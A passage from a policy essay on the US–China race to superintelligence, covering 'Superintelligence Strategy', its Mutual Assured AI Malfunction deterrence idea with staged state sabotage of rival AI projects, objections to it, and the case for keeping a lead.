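Eric Schmidt, who had done as much as anyone to promote the competition premise, also became a leading critic of an American race to superintelligence in March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that an American project to gain sole control of the technology would invite attack. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies and worked for the Pentagon.

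The three authors thought that China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. If the Americans lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, they could dictate terms to China. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. The United States could not hide the project, because the site would be visible to satellites and a large share of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

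Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that a race would make governments reckless. During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red", and officials who felt the same about AI might accept a risk of losing control of 10 per cent or more. Their enmity would be above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set when scientists on the original Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

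*Superintelligence Strategy* criticised the USCC's proposal by name, describing it as a plan for a desert compound that would seek a monopoly on superintelligence. That description goes well beyond the USCC's brief recommendation. It is closer to the AGI memo that SCSP, Schmidt's own think tank, had published two months earlier, which included several Manhattan Projects and a computing cluster on a military base. The March paper does not list the memo among its references or explain the difference.

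SCSP and its chairman, Schmidt, therefore gave conflicting advice, but he may not have changed his mind between January and March. He may have disagreed with the memo from the start. He may also have thought that building AGI for national security was different from seeking a monopoly, though China could hardly have relied on that distinction.

The two documents share one idea, attacking a rival's AI. SCSP wanted the president to have that option, and Schmidt and his co-authors recognised that China would have it too. The 2025 paper proposes moving the focus from "winning the race to superintelligence" to deterrence, a large change from 2021, when Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win".

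### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could do so in stages:

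1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly interfere with training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or power supplies.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that cyber attacks would probably make physical strikes unnecessary. It presents this as a description of the existing situation, not a call for attacks. A country could try to protect its project by building underground, but construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

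They proposed several ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain in advance what they would attack and how far they would go. They would build large data centres away from cities, allow some inspections, and agree not to fortify their projects. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

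The standoff was meant to be temporary. The hope was that countries would eventually agree to develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision, and to share the benefits.

Schmidt had rejected a race to superintelligence, but he and his co-authors kept much of the competition premise. They wanted the Western world to stay "at the forefront" of AI and called for more chip factories outside Taiwan, more drones, stricter enforcement of export controls, and easier immigration for AI scientists. The commission had recommended most of these measures in 2021.

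### Objections to MAIM

One objection is that nobody knows when to attack. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can run a chatbot or train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that agreeing on thresholds was hard. If the threshold is too low, countries will sabotage ordinary commercial work, and if it is too high, the dangerous system may exist before anyone acts.

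Sabotage may also fail. Rendall and colleagues thought it unclear whether cyber attacks would be enough, and found it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. A threat that a government is unlikely to carry out, or that would only delay a project for a few weeks, will not deter much. Leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously would also see no reason to attack.

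Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction discourages each side from attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being willing to attack first, before a rival's AI has harmed anyone. The country attacked might then retaliate.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the strategist Karl Mueller pointed out that a government may not know who was behind a covert attack, so it cannot punish the attacker with confidence and might blame the wrong country. Mueller also listed hardening and hiding AGI facilities among the ways to discourage attacks. Those are sensible precautions for one country, but if both countries took them, neither could rely on MAIM.

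These objections are stronger against MAIM as a lasting system than against the warning behind it. Even unreliable sabotage can make a race dangerous. If China might attack an American superintelligence project, the United States has to consider that risk before starting one.

Company projects could face the same threat. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence were already under way. In June 2025, Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence effort.

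### The case for keeping a lead

Supporters of a race can accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still want the United States to get there first. Their best argument is that a lead gives the leader time to be careful. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports him. In the worked case, a gap of 0.4 left the leader with a 60 per cent chance of disaster when enmity was 1. With a gap of 1, it could have taken full precautions and still won. Because a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one, allowing China to catch up could make both countries less safe.

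They also argue that China might not match American restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues, who opposed a Manhattan Project for AI, rejected a voluntary pause for this reason. Armed forces want many of the abilities that make AI dangerous, such as hacking, and no one can reliably check that a rival has stopped developing them. If the United States paused alone, the first superintelligence might come from a government that cared less about safety.

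The loss could also be permanent. A government with superintelligence might be able to watch everyone, predict opposition and defeat any foreign army. Past dictatorships ended through revolt, war or the death of a leader, and such a government might be safe from all three. Rendall and colleagues called the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, although they opposed the race.

A lead could also give democracies something to bargain with. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*) that democracies should gain "robust military superiority" and then offer to share the benefits of powerful AI more widely.

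In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gave a different reason to move quickly. She thought the most dangerous time would be a long period in which neither side knew what the other could do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and reduce the risk of miscalculation. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge raises the risk, but they were studying accidents and she was studying war. Openness could make war less likely while making accidents more likely.

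### What the evidence supports

The American lead is too short for Aschenbrenner's plan. The 2026 estimates of the lead range from three to eight months, so six months of extra safety work would use up most or all of it.

It is also unclear who could use a lead over China to pause. A company that stopped for six months would fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on preparing for AGI, wrote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry was already leading companies to cut corners. According to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, Anthropic removed a safety commitment from its policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic warned in its policy that pausing while others advanced could make the world less safe.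 That may be right, but the company's decision also shows how a race can weaken precautions even at a developer that takes the dangers seriously.

A national project or a binding law could force every American company to slow down together, but the competition premise gives officials no reason to order this. If they judge each policy by whether it helps to win, they will always object to a delay for safety, because it uses up some of the lead. Aschenbrenner's argument also needs a rule about when safety comes first, and the commission's call to win did not include one. Rendall and colleagues thought the Trump administration had shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human aims. This is somewhat harsh, since the 2025 Action Plan included some safety research and testing, but the plan set no point at which the country should slow down.

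History gives little support for bargaining from a lead. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. A lead in superintelligence might give the United States more leverage than its atomic monopoly did, but the Soviet Union responded to that monopoly by working harder to end it.

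The fear that China will not match American restraint is reasonable, though there is little evidence about restraint on superintelligence because neither country has tried it. China did join the United States in 2024 in promising human control over nuclear weapons, but that promise required China to give up little, and nobody can verify it. The United States has not behaved as though losing would be catastrophic. Rendall and colleagues noted that it had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials may have given in to lobbying or doubted that AGI was near, but they probably would not have allowed sales that could help China win if they had believed losing was as bad as extinction.

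Experts disagree most about whether a loss would be permanent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argued that AGI would not let a country safely disarm or invade a nuclear power. He reasoned that the attack would be extremely complicated, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and other methods of delivery. If he is right, the United States could come second and still protect itself, so it would have little reason to accept a high risk of disaster. Even if he is wrong, an American victory has dangers that are missing from the model, which values a team's own success at 1. Rendall and colleagues warned that a monopoly on superintelligence could help an American leader become a dictator.

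Sharing safety research is easier to defend than racing or a unilateral pause, because it does not require trust or a treaty. It makes precautions easier for everyone to take, including whoever develops advanced AI first. But methods that make an AI follow its owner's instructions more reliably would be just as useful to a repressive government.
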